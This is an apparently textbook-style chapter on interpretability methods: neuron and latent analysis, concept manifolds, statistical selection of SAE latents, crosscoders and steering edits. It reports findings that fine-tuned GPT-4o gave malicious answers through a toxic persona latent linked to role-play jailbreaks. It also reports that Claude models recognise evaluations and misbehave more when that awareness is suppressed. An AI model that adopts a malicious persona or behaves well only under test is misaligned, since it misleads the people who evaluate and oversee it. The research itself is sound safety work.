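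Tigges and colleagues tested their written descriptions of neurons by giving them to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and filled in its strong activations using only the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that filling in strong activations could have reversed.

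A few weeks later, the blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which was not peer reviewed, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, an average of about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the count includes an expert that is always active.

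The two counts are compatible because preserving every prediction the model makes takes 286,000 neurons, while choosing between "is" and "are" takes only the 200 in the verb circuit. A researcher who traces one behaviour to a few hundred neurons has no reason to expect that those neurons do nothing else, since the model needs thousands per layer on every token.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct favours the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automated description of when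 it fires doesn't mention John, but its effect on the output is the same in both contexts.

The sign of an edit matters. The same neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, by adding $-w_v$ to the residual stream, so a researcher has to lower the activation to promote "John" more. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact.

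Changing the activation of one neuron can sometimes change a model's reply. The *Neuron Persona Library* records a model's answers to "Who are you?" while each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies went off topic. A strong artificial push can disturb a computation that the neuron normally has little to do with, so a neuron that produces such a reply isn't necessarily part of how the model represents its identity.

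Averages over prompts work less well for neurons than the edit formula suggests. If most of a neuron's effect comes from a few per cent of tokens, its mean activation mostly describes tokens on which it has little effect. Positive and negative activations can also cancel. A neuron that is at 4 on half of the French prompts, −4 on the other half, and 0 on all English prompts has a difference in means of zero, although its activation separates the languages perfectly. Counting how often the neuron goes above a high threshold or below a low one in each group would reveal the difference.

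### Features that take up several dimensions

A neuron, like a latent, writes along one direction, but some properties need more than one. In several models, for example, the representations of the days of the week form a cycle, which needs at least two dimensions. In an idealised version, the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at about 51°, Wednesday at 103° and Thursday at 154°.

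A standard SAE can represent this circle with three latents at 120° to one another, with up to two of them active on each day. (Two latents wouldn't be enough, because codes cannot be negative, so two directions only reach the wedge between them.) It can also use seven latents, one for each day, with one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours seven, but none of these latents shows that the days form a cycle.

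Splitting goes further when the property is continuous, such as the time of day on a 24-hour circle. If only one latent is active at a time, each latent has to cover an arc and reconstructs only the middle of it exactly. Seven evenly spaced latents leave an average error of 6.4% of the squared length, and 24 leave 0.6%. A wider dictionary can always reduce the error by dividing the circle into smaller arcs.

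An SAE can avoid this if it decides whether to activate a whole block of directions at once. The copy becomes

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_g D_g z_g$$

where the columns of $D_g$ are the directions in block $g$, $z_g$ is the list of their strengths, and the penalty counts the blocks with a nonzero $z_g$. The weekday circle then costs one active block on any day. Rotating the axes within a block changes neither the copy nor the number of active blocks, so the individual directions in a block have no fixed meaning and a researcher shouldn't try to label them. The researcher also has to choose the size of the blocks, and a block that is too large can merge properties that the model keeps separate.

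Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a method that finds meaningful subspaces without labels. In vision models, the feature for a rabbit has a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears in one part of the subspace and the face in another. As a wolf walks in a video, the activations move within their subspace. Balsam expects different parts of a model to need different units. He thinks a subspace method suits the residual stream, MLPs are already fairly sparse, and attention needs an approach that breaks down the model's weights.

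To intervene on a subspace, let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it. The coordinates of an activation in the subspace are $V^\top x$, and replacing them with chosen coordinates $c$ gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + V(c - V^\top x)$$

For an ablation, $c$ is the average over many prompts. It could also come from another prompt, which would move that prompt's day of the week into this one. Ablating only one direction is not enough, because a later layer could still recover the day from the other. If a researcher removes the horizontal coordinate of the weekday circle, the vertical coordinates from Monday to Sunday are 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78, which are all different.

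Covariance is more useful here than it was for single features. If the seven days are equally common, the variance in the plane is 0.5 in every direction and the participation ratio is 2. Principal components identify the plane but not particular axes within it, because a circle has no preferred axes. The difference in means between texts that mention a day of the week and texts that do not gives no information about which day it is, because the seven points average to the centre of the circle.

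### Properties that lie on a curve

The weekday points occupy only a circle within their plane. Researchers call such a low-dimensional curved shape a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, say that the word is "partly convention" and partly hope, since nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on template sentences in which only one quantity varied, and took the principal components of the activations. Days of the week lay on a cycle, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Ages and temperatures also formed smooth curves, and nearby points had similar meanings.

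A curve can help later layers pick out a single value. If the model represented the days as seven points along a straight line, the dot product of an activation with any fixed direction would rise or fall steadily from Monday to Sunday, so no single threshold could pick out Wednesday. On the circle, the dot product with Wednesday's direction is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for every other day. A neuron that applies a threshold of 0.8 to this dot product would respond only to Wednesday.

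Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It captures the manifold if the same small group of latents is active everywhere on it and their directions span the subspace that contains it. It tiles the manifold if different latents are active on different parts of it. They prove a condition for capture. For a plane, this includes every pair of decoder directions in the dictionary having a cosine similarity below one third. That is hard to meet in regions of real dictionaries where many directions lie close together, and the proof applies to an idealised encoder.

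They then built artificial data from known manifolds in 128 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 512 latents. Capture was best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents. With many more, several redundant latents were active at each point and none was very specific, which they call dilution. SAEs trained on real activations also learned a mixture of capture and tiling. Some stretches of a curve had more latents than they needed, and others had several latents that duplicated each other. There are many equally good ways to tile one curve, which would help explain why dictionaries trained from different random starts disagree.

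The latents that share a manifold leave a statistical trace. If they capture it jointly, they tend to be active together, and if they tile it, one being active makes the others less likely. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets, to a table showing which latents were active on which inputs:

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big)$$

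Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ sets how often it is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive for latents that tend to occur together and negative for those that exclude each other. On the artificial data, the strong couplings grouped the latents by manifold, and decoding each group recovered that manifold's shape. In real models the method found known manifolds and some new ones. Comparing decoder directions, as earlier work had done, was not always enough to find them. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of properties.

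Steering on a curve differs from steering along a line even in the simple weekday example. The table shows four ways to move an activation from Monday towards Thursday.

| Edit to a Monday activation | Angle | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| Add Thursday's direction at strength 1 | 77° | 0.45 |
| Add Thursday's direction at strength 2 | 133° | 1.18 |
| Go halfway to Thursday in a straight line | 77° | 0.22 |
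| Go halfway to Thursday along the circle | 77° | 1 |

Adding Thursday's direction to a Monday activation never quite brings it to Thursday's angle, because the Monday component remains, and at high strengths the activation ends up far outside the circle. A researcher with one latent per day would have to switch Monday off and Thursday on in the same edit. Moving the activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday reaches Thursday but passes close to the centre, where the activation corresponds to no particular day. Only moving it along the circle keeps it among activations that the model produces naturally.

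Bhalla and colleagues steered gradually between the average activations for pairs of values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The probabilities of the matching words changed smoothly and predictably, and the same held for tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code. So the curves affect what the model writes. But a straight line between neighbouring days would do almost as well, since on the ideal circle its midpoint is 0.90 of the radius from the centre. Distant pairs are a better test of whether the curved path matters. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single latents is often brittle because it pushes activations off the manifold, which fits the table.

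Population averages can provide the points on the curve, but not one vector that works everywhere on it. The average for Thursday minus the average for Monday is a vector that moves Monday exactly to Thursday. Adding it to a Tuesday activation, in the hope of moving three days ahead to Friday, gives an angle of 136°, between Wednesday and Thursday, at a distance of 1.76. What carries over from one day to another is a rotation by 154° within the plane:

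$$x_{\text{new}} = x + V(R - I)V^\top x$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $I$ leaves everything unchanged, and the centre of the circle is at zero. To use this edit, a researcher needs the plane, the centre and the order of the days around the circle. The seven averages give all of these, as long as the prompts for the different days are otherwise alike.

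## Choosing latents by comparing groups of prompts or versions of a model

Someone who wants to change one behaviour has to pick a few latents from a dictionary that may hold millions. Researchers usually run two groups of prompts through one model, or the same prompts through two versions of a model. They then score each latent by how much its activation differs and start with the highest-scoring ones.

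### Four rankings of the same latents

*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) contains a simple version of the recipe. For each latent, it computes the difference in mean activation between a corpus of texts that show a behaviour and a neutral corpus. It then keeps the $k$ latents with the largest differences and builds one steering vector from their decoder directions. Adding this vector should bring out the behaviour, and subtracting it should suppress the behaviour. The method uses an SAE because a vector made from a few selective latents should carry fewer unrelated properties than a difference in means over the model's whole activations.

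Other projects rank latents by correlation or by a separate test for each latent. A common choice is a rank test, which uses only the order of the activations, not their size. Its result can be written as an AUROC, with ties counted as half. Ranking by a probe's coefficients gives another order. The table applies all four methods to invented latents, with equal numbers of French and English prompts.

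| Latent | Activation | Difference in means | Correlation | Rank test | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 40 on 10% of French prompts, otherwise 0 | 4.0 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.013 |
| Always on | averages 33 on French and 30 on English, with a spread of 10 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.007 |
| Reliable | 1 on 90% of French and 10% of English prompts | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Faint | 0.1 on 30% of French and 10% of English prompts | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.1 |

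The difference in means puts the rare latent first because its activations are large, although it is zero on nine out of ten French prompts. The probe coefficient puts the faint latent first because it measures how much the prediction changes per unit of activation, so it tends to be large for latents whose activations stay near zero. Correlation and the rank test adjust for scale and put the reliable latent first, but they order the bottom two differently. The rank test puts the rare latent last because most of its comparisons are ties at zero, even though it never fires on English.

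The best ranking depends on the planned intervention. Ablating the rare latent has a large effect on 10% of French prompts and none on the rest, while ablating the reliable one has a small effect on nearly all of them.

### Other differences between the groups

All of these scores pick up anything that differs between the two groups, as the difference in means did when French texts contained more code. Topic is the most obvious problem. If the harmful requests in a dataset are mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, the top-ranked latents for "refusal" may be latents for weapons and food. Pairs such as "how do I kill a process" and "how do I kill a person" help because their wording is similar but only one is harmful.

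Differences in prompt length are easier to overlook. Suppose a latent fires once at the start of every prompt, with a strength of 8. Its average activation per token is 0.8 over a 10-token prompt and 0.2 over a 40-token prompt, so it appears more active in whichever group has shorter prompts. Taking each prompt's highest activation instead creates a bias toward longer prompts. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens fires at least once in 10% of the 10-token prompts and in 33% of the 40-token prompts.

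Groups of prompts can also differ in the answers they call for. In a task about which language people speak in a country, some prompts lead to "Turkish" and others to "French", and a latent that tracks Turkey will correlate with the model's score on the task if the model is more confident about Turkey. Guo and colleagues therefore sort prompts into strata that share a task, an answer and a length in tokens, and compute every quantity within a stratum. When they pooled the strata, differences between strata accounted for most of the typical probe coefficient. The resulting groups are small because few prompts match on all three.

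### Thousands of tests at once

Even when the groups are perfectly matched, testing many latents produces false positives. The test for each latent gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the latent were unrelated to the groups. If a dictionary has 16,384 latents and none is related to the behaviour, about 819 will still pass a 5% threshold. The best of these will have impressive scores, and a determined reader can usually interpret a latent's top passages in a way that fits the behaviour.

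Even if 200 of the latents are truly connected to the behaviour and the test finds them all, it also passes about 809 unrelated latents, so about 80% of those selected are false positives.

The strictest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 latents, this means a p-value below about 0.000003. It keeps the chance of even one false hit under 5% but discards many weak, real ones. A less strict remedy is to repeat the test on fresh prompts. Of the 819 false hits, about 41 would pass a second test at 5%, and about two would pass a third. The second set of prompts also gives a fairer estimate of the size of each difference, because the latents at the top of the first list tend to be ones whose differences were inflated by chance. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and a separate 1,755 to measure their effects.

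The usual compromise controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false hits among all hits. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of false hits that the researcher will accept. It keeps the first $k$ latents. In the example with 200 real latents and $q = 0.1$, the cut-off settles near 0.0014 and lets in about 22 false hits, provided the real latents all have smaller p-values than that. Guo and colleagues applied the procedure separately within each task. Its guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Latents that tile a curve exclude one another, so it is not obvious that a dictionary meets this condition.

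These corrections don't help when the groups are badly matched. If the French prompts are longer in both the first and second sets, a latent that tracks length will pass every test, because its association with the groups is real.

### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrows a method from statistics that copes with correlated latents. Each latent gets a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but that the procedure generates without using the labels. A single probe then receives all the latents and all the knockoffs, and the score for latent $j$ is the difference between the sizes of the two coefficients:

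$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, the probe has no reason to prefer it to its copy, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with a score below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless latents have a score above $t$. Write $N_-(t)$ for the number of latents with a score of $-t$ or lower, and $N_+(t)$ for the number with a score of $t$ or higher. The method finds the smallest $t$ at which the estimated share of false hits is no more than $q$, and selects every latent that scores at least that much:

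$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

Enkhbayar tested the method on a published dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia 70M, with 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than latents, so he kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored below −0.158.

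He concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The second claim is too strong, because the method limits false positives but not false negatives. A latent that fails may have a signal too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences. A latent can also fail because another latent carries the same information, as happens when a dictionary splits one property into several latents. The probe may then need only one of them.

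He also interprets strongly negative scores, which went as low as −0.445, as a sign of misleading latents. But the method's threshold depends on useless latents producing negative scores by chance, which could also explain these scores. The selected latents' scores are 5.4 times as large in absolute value as those of the rejected latents, but this difference is uninformative because the latents were selected by score.

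The guarantee is only approximate because Enkhbayar generates the knockoffs from a normal distribution, whereas a latent's activations are zero on most tokens and never negative. His construction also uses one setting for all 512 latents. If any latents are nearly redundant, this setting shrinks, every knockoff closely resembles its original, and the test loses power. The evidence is also limited to one small model, one layer and one random seed, and the probe's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used to fit it. Selecting the most active latents first probably excluded the rare, specific ones that make dictionaries attractive. Enkhbayar notes that the method finds associations and that causal claims would also need interventions.

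### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Model diffing compares two versions of a model. Researchers can give both versions the same text, so that topic, length and answer don't differ between them. The best-known result of this approach concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

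*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this and found that it was not specific to code. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. To measure misalignment, they asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o count the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

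The training data contained nothing about banks, so Wang and colleagues looked for the change inside the model.

1. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token, on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They used ordinary pre-training text, in the expectation that the relevant representations form during pre-training.
2. They ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, averaged each latent's activation over all the tokens outside the system message, and subtracted.
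3. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models and numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase. The first 1,000 became candidates.
4. They added each candidate's decoder direction to every token's activation in the original GPT-4o, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation in that layer. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment.
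5. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and took the highest one that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. The ten latents with the strongest effect made up the final list.

They also repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 questions, which matches the situation of someone who doesn't yet know what has gone wrong.

| Rank on the 44 questions | Description | Rank on fine-tuning data |
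|---|---|---|
| 10 | toxic persona | 58 |
| 89 | sarcastic advice | 73 |
| 31 | sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| 55 | sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| 340 | "what not to do" | 795 |
| 274 | conflict in fiction | below 1,000 |
| 401 | miscellaneous fiction | 573 |
| 249 | understatement | 322 |
| 269 | scathing reviews | 316 |
| 573 | first-person narrative | below 1,000 |

The comparison narrowed 2.1 million latents to 1,000, and steering experiments narrowed those to the ten in the table. None of the nine latents whose activation grew most is among the ten, and four of the ten rank in the top 100 by that measure. The four that steer misalignment most strongly come first in the table, and all four also rank in the top 100 on the fine-tuning data.

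Latent #10 has the largest effect. In pre-training text it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and especially on those that give the model a character to play. Its peak activation separates these role-play jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent because it seems to represent a type of character rather than a single trait.

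Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The other latents had different effects. Steering with #10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with #31, the sarcasm latent, did. The fine-tuned models also differed in how they misbehaved, and none matched the pattern produced by steering with any single latent.

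Wang and colleagues tested one explanation for why training on bad car advice raises such a latent. They steered the original model with #10 and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on all the sets of wrong advice and got worse on almost all the sets of correct advice. A model that already represents an unscrupulous character can therefore lower its training loss by using that representation more, which also brings out the character's other habits. Some of the evidence doesn't rely on the SAE. When they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, it sometimes referred in its written reasoning to playing a "bad boy" persona.

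The latent could also give early warning of misalignment. The increase in its activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. Its activation rose substantially when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Even mild misalignment appeared only when 25% of the data was bad health advice, or 75% was insecure code. However, some models fine-tuned on ordinary human-written text gave a few nasty answers while #10's activation stayed fairly low. Wang and colleagues think this is a separate effect, linked to the models becoming incoherent.

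Further fine-tuning reduced misalignment in the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 training steps on secure code, misalignment fell to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. At four examples per step, that makes 140 examples, though the paper gives 120. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, which is more surprising because health advice has nothing to do with code. This correction was less complete, however. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona latent did not return to its original level. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully disappeared after 180 steps.

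Wang and colleagues describe their case as fairly easy. They knew which behaviour to look for, had questions that brought it out and a grader that could recognise it, and compared models separated by only a short period of training. They used the same 44 questions to rank, choose and score the latents, so the reported effects of the chosen latents are probably somewhat too high. However, they also used several fine-tuned models and a broader set of test prompts, so the main result is unlikely to be an accident of selection.

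### Cancelling changes that any training would cause

A raw increase in a latent's activation combines the change of interest with everything else that fine-tuning did. For example, training a model on either bad or good advice about cars may make it activate latents for engines more strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a contrast that cancels out changes due only to the subject of the training data. In each subject area, it then takes the 200 latents that rose most as possible causes of misalignment, and the 200 that fell most as candidates for steering upwards to restore good behaviour. Finally, the researchers read the latents' descriptions and prioritise those about jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or mockery, as well as latents for refusal and empathy that have weakened. This manual step makes the list more relevant but less likely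 to contain surprises, because latents whose descriptions don't fit expectations tend to drop out.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) applies a double comparison to image generators that someone has altered to remove a concept. For each latent $i$, it measures the contrast between paired inputs with and without the concept, once in the original model ($\mu_{N,i}$ on average) and once in the altered one ($\mu_{E,i}$). Two quantities follow, leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero:

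$$A_i = \frac{|\mu_{N,i}|}{\text{Std}(d_{N,i})}, \qquad R_i = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{sign}(\mu_{N,i})\,\mu_{E,i}}{|\mu_{N,i}|},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $d_{N,i}$ is the contrast for a single pair, so $A_i$ is large when the latent responds to the concept consistently. $R_i$ is the share of the contrast that remains after the alteration, clipped to between 0 and 1. The score $A_i(1-R_i)$ ranks the latents that the alteration suppressed, and $A_iR_i$ ranks those that persist. A latent with an average contrast of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the original model, and an average contrast of 0.5 in the altered one, scores 1.5 for suppression and 0.5 for persistence. Because both scores are based on the contrast, a latent can count as suppressed while its activation stays high, as long as it no longer distinguishes the concept from its absence.

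### Suppression tests before a model's release

Anthropic has used model comparison followed by steering on its own models before release, and reports the results in system cards, which document a model's capabilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Anthropic's first to use evaluation tools from mechanistic interpretability. It traces how the model's internal representations changed during training, and describes experiments that inhibit its representations of evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that a situation is a test.

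*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations over the course of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Latents related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", fired more often over the same period. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model to suppress these latents. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Even with the latents suppressed, it was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

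If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the test overstates how well it will behave in use. Anthropic concluded that this recognition "influences some of its alignment-relevant behavior", even when the model doesn't mention it. Misbehaviour may also rise after steering because strong steering disrupts computations unrelated to evaluation. Suppressing unrelated latents at the same strength is the natural control, since it should cause similar disruption.

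Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) again includes both a comparison of model versions and a suppression test. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in multi-turn audits. For Opus 4.6, it also did so in tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge, and tried to estimate how much evaluation awareness the model has without voicing it. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

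### How a crosscoder can make shared latents look specific to one version

Wang and colleagues used a dictionary trained on the base model, so they could only see changes in properties that the base model's dictionary already covered. Longer training might create new ones, and for this they suggest a crosscoder. Each latent $j$ then has one activation $f_j$ but two decoder directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the base direction has a length of zero, the latent seems to exist only in the chat version. The standard measure compares the two lengths:

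$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

It is 1 for a latent that only the chat model uses, 0 for one that only the base model uses, and 0.5 when the lengths are equal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many latents with a value near 1 are not specific to the chat model at all. They traced the mistake to the $L_1$ penalty, which for a crosscoder is

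$$\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

The first failure, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, is an extreme form of the shrinkage found in ordinary SAEs. Suppose a property has strength 0.4 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and $\lambda = 0.4$. Each contribution shrinks by $\lambda/2$, leaving 0.2 in the chat model and nothing in the base model. $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is then 1, although the base model has the property at half the chat model's strength. The missing 0.2 ends up in the base model's error term.

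The other mistake, latent decoupling, can happen even when the property is equally strong in both models. If its strength is 1 in each, a single shared latent adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the sparsity penalty. A pair of latents that fire together, one with only a chat direction and one with only a base direction, adds the same amount. Both options rebuild the activations exactly, so the training loss doesn't favour either, but the pair looks like two properties, each unique to one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the chat-only and base-only latents had a cosine similarity of 1.

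They detect both mistakes by latent scaling. For each suspicious latent, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its chat direction that best accounts for the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model, and divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. In the shrinkage example the multiples are 1 and 2, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model. Fitting $\beta$ separately to the base model's error term and reconstruction shows which mistake occurred, because shrinkage leaves the property in the error term and decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

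Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the $L_1$ penalty, 3,176 latents looked chat-only, but most of them failed the test. When BatchTopK replaced the penalty, most latents that looked chat-only passed. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs, with a fixed average number per input. It does not penalize the length of a direction, so training doesn't push a small base direction to zero. It also favors a shared latent over a pair of latents, because the pair uses up two of the limited number of active latents.

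They also tested whether the chosen latents affect the model's output. They took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of a set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Then they measured the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ reduced the divergence by 50% over the first nine tokens measured, against 6% for the other half. With the $L_1$ crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. Ranking the same $L_1$ latents by latent scaling instead nearly closed the gap between the two crosscoders, so the $L_1$ crosscoder did contain useful latents, but $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ had ranked them too low.

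Many of the BatchTopK latents were easy to interpret. One fires when the user states something false, one fires on questions about the model's own feelings, and several fire on different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's replies, so averaging over only the words of a conversation would leave out much of their activity.

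Neither crosscoder captures all the differences between the two versions. Adding every latent reduced the divergence by 78% over the first nine tokens but by only 59% over whole replies, where the error term accounted for at least as much of the difference as the latents did. Minder and colleagues also studied only middle layers of small models. A crosscoder cannot distinguish a property that chat training created from one the base model already had but that now appears on different inputs.

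## Setting the size and place of an intervention from population data

After ranking latents to get a shortlist, a researcher who wants to change the model still has to decide how far to move a latent and on which tokens. Population statistics, such as a latent's average activation on French prompts, can be used to choose these settings, but a value that describes thousands of tokens well can be a poor setting for an individual token.

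### Formulas for editing one latent

The usual edits all move the activation $x$ along the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ and differ only in how far they move it. Here $f_i$ is the latent's code on the current token and $\bar f_i$ is its average code over some reference set of tokens.

| Edit | New activation |
|---|---|
| Add the direction at strength $\alpha$ | $x + \alpha\,d_i$ |
| Clamp the latent to $c$ | $x + (c - f_i)\,d_i$ |
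| Zero-ablate | $x - f_i\,d_i$ |
| Mean-ablate | $x + (\bar f_i - f_i)\,d_i$ |

Zero ablation clamps a latent to zero, and mean ablation clamps it to its average. Clamping sets the latent to the same value $c$ on every token, while adding shifts it by the same amount on every token. If a latent is at 4 on one token and 0 on the next, adding 2 gives 6 and 2, but clamping to 2 lowers the first and raises the second. A clamp therefore strengthens a latent on every token only if $c$ is above the latent's maximum.

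The choice between zero and the average matters most for latents that are always on. If a latent varies between 9 and 11 around an average of 10, zero-ablation moves every activation by about 10 and mean-ablation moves it by at most 1. For a latent that is inactive on most tokens, the average is close to zero, so mean-ablation gives it a small nonzero activation on every token.

All four formulas start from $x$, so they keep the error term $e$. A researcher who passes on the edited reconstruction instead gets

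$$\hat{x} + (c - f_i)\,d_i = x + (c - f_i)\,d_i - e$$

Dropping a sparse autoencoder's error term can change the activation more than the edit does. If activations typically lie 10 from their mean and the error is a fifth of the variance, as Gao and colleagues estimated for GPT-4, dropping the error moves the activation by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Ablating a latent with a value of 4 moves it less than that. The right baseline for an edited run without the error term is therefore a run that also drops it but edits nothing.

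### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known example of clamping, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues set latents to multiples of their maximum activation over the SAE's training text. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum at every token of every input, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

Other interventions used smaller multiples of the latent's maximum. Setting a latent for errors in code to 3 times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. With the same latent at −5 times its maximum, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that the program would have produced without it. The encoder never outputs negative codes, but a researcher can set one, which subtracts the decoder direction. Raising a latent for addition to 5 times its maximum made the model answer 3 for a program that multiplies 1 by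 2.

In the same week, Anthropic put a version of the model with a strengthened bridge latent online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it advised a user with $10 to use it to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The announcement does not specify how much the latent was strengthened in this version.

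Population data supply only the unit for these interventions, the latent's maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues found the multiplier by trial, usually between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. They usually needed values outside the range the latent reaches on ordinary text. They suspect this is because natural text activates several related latents together, while the clamp moves only one. Clamping a latent at 10 times its maximum also can't show what it does at its usual strength. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's activations at that strength are unrelated to the bridge.

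### The four choices in a target

"Make the model talk about the bridge" is a goal. A target, which someone else could carry out, consists of four choices:

- which latent to change
- in which direction
- by how much
- at which tokens

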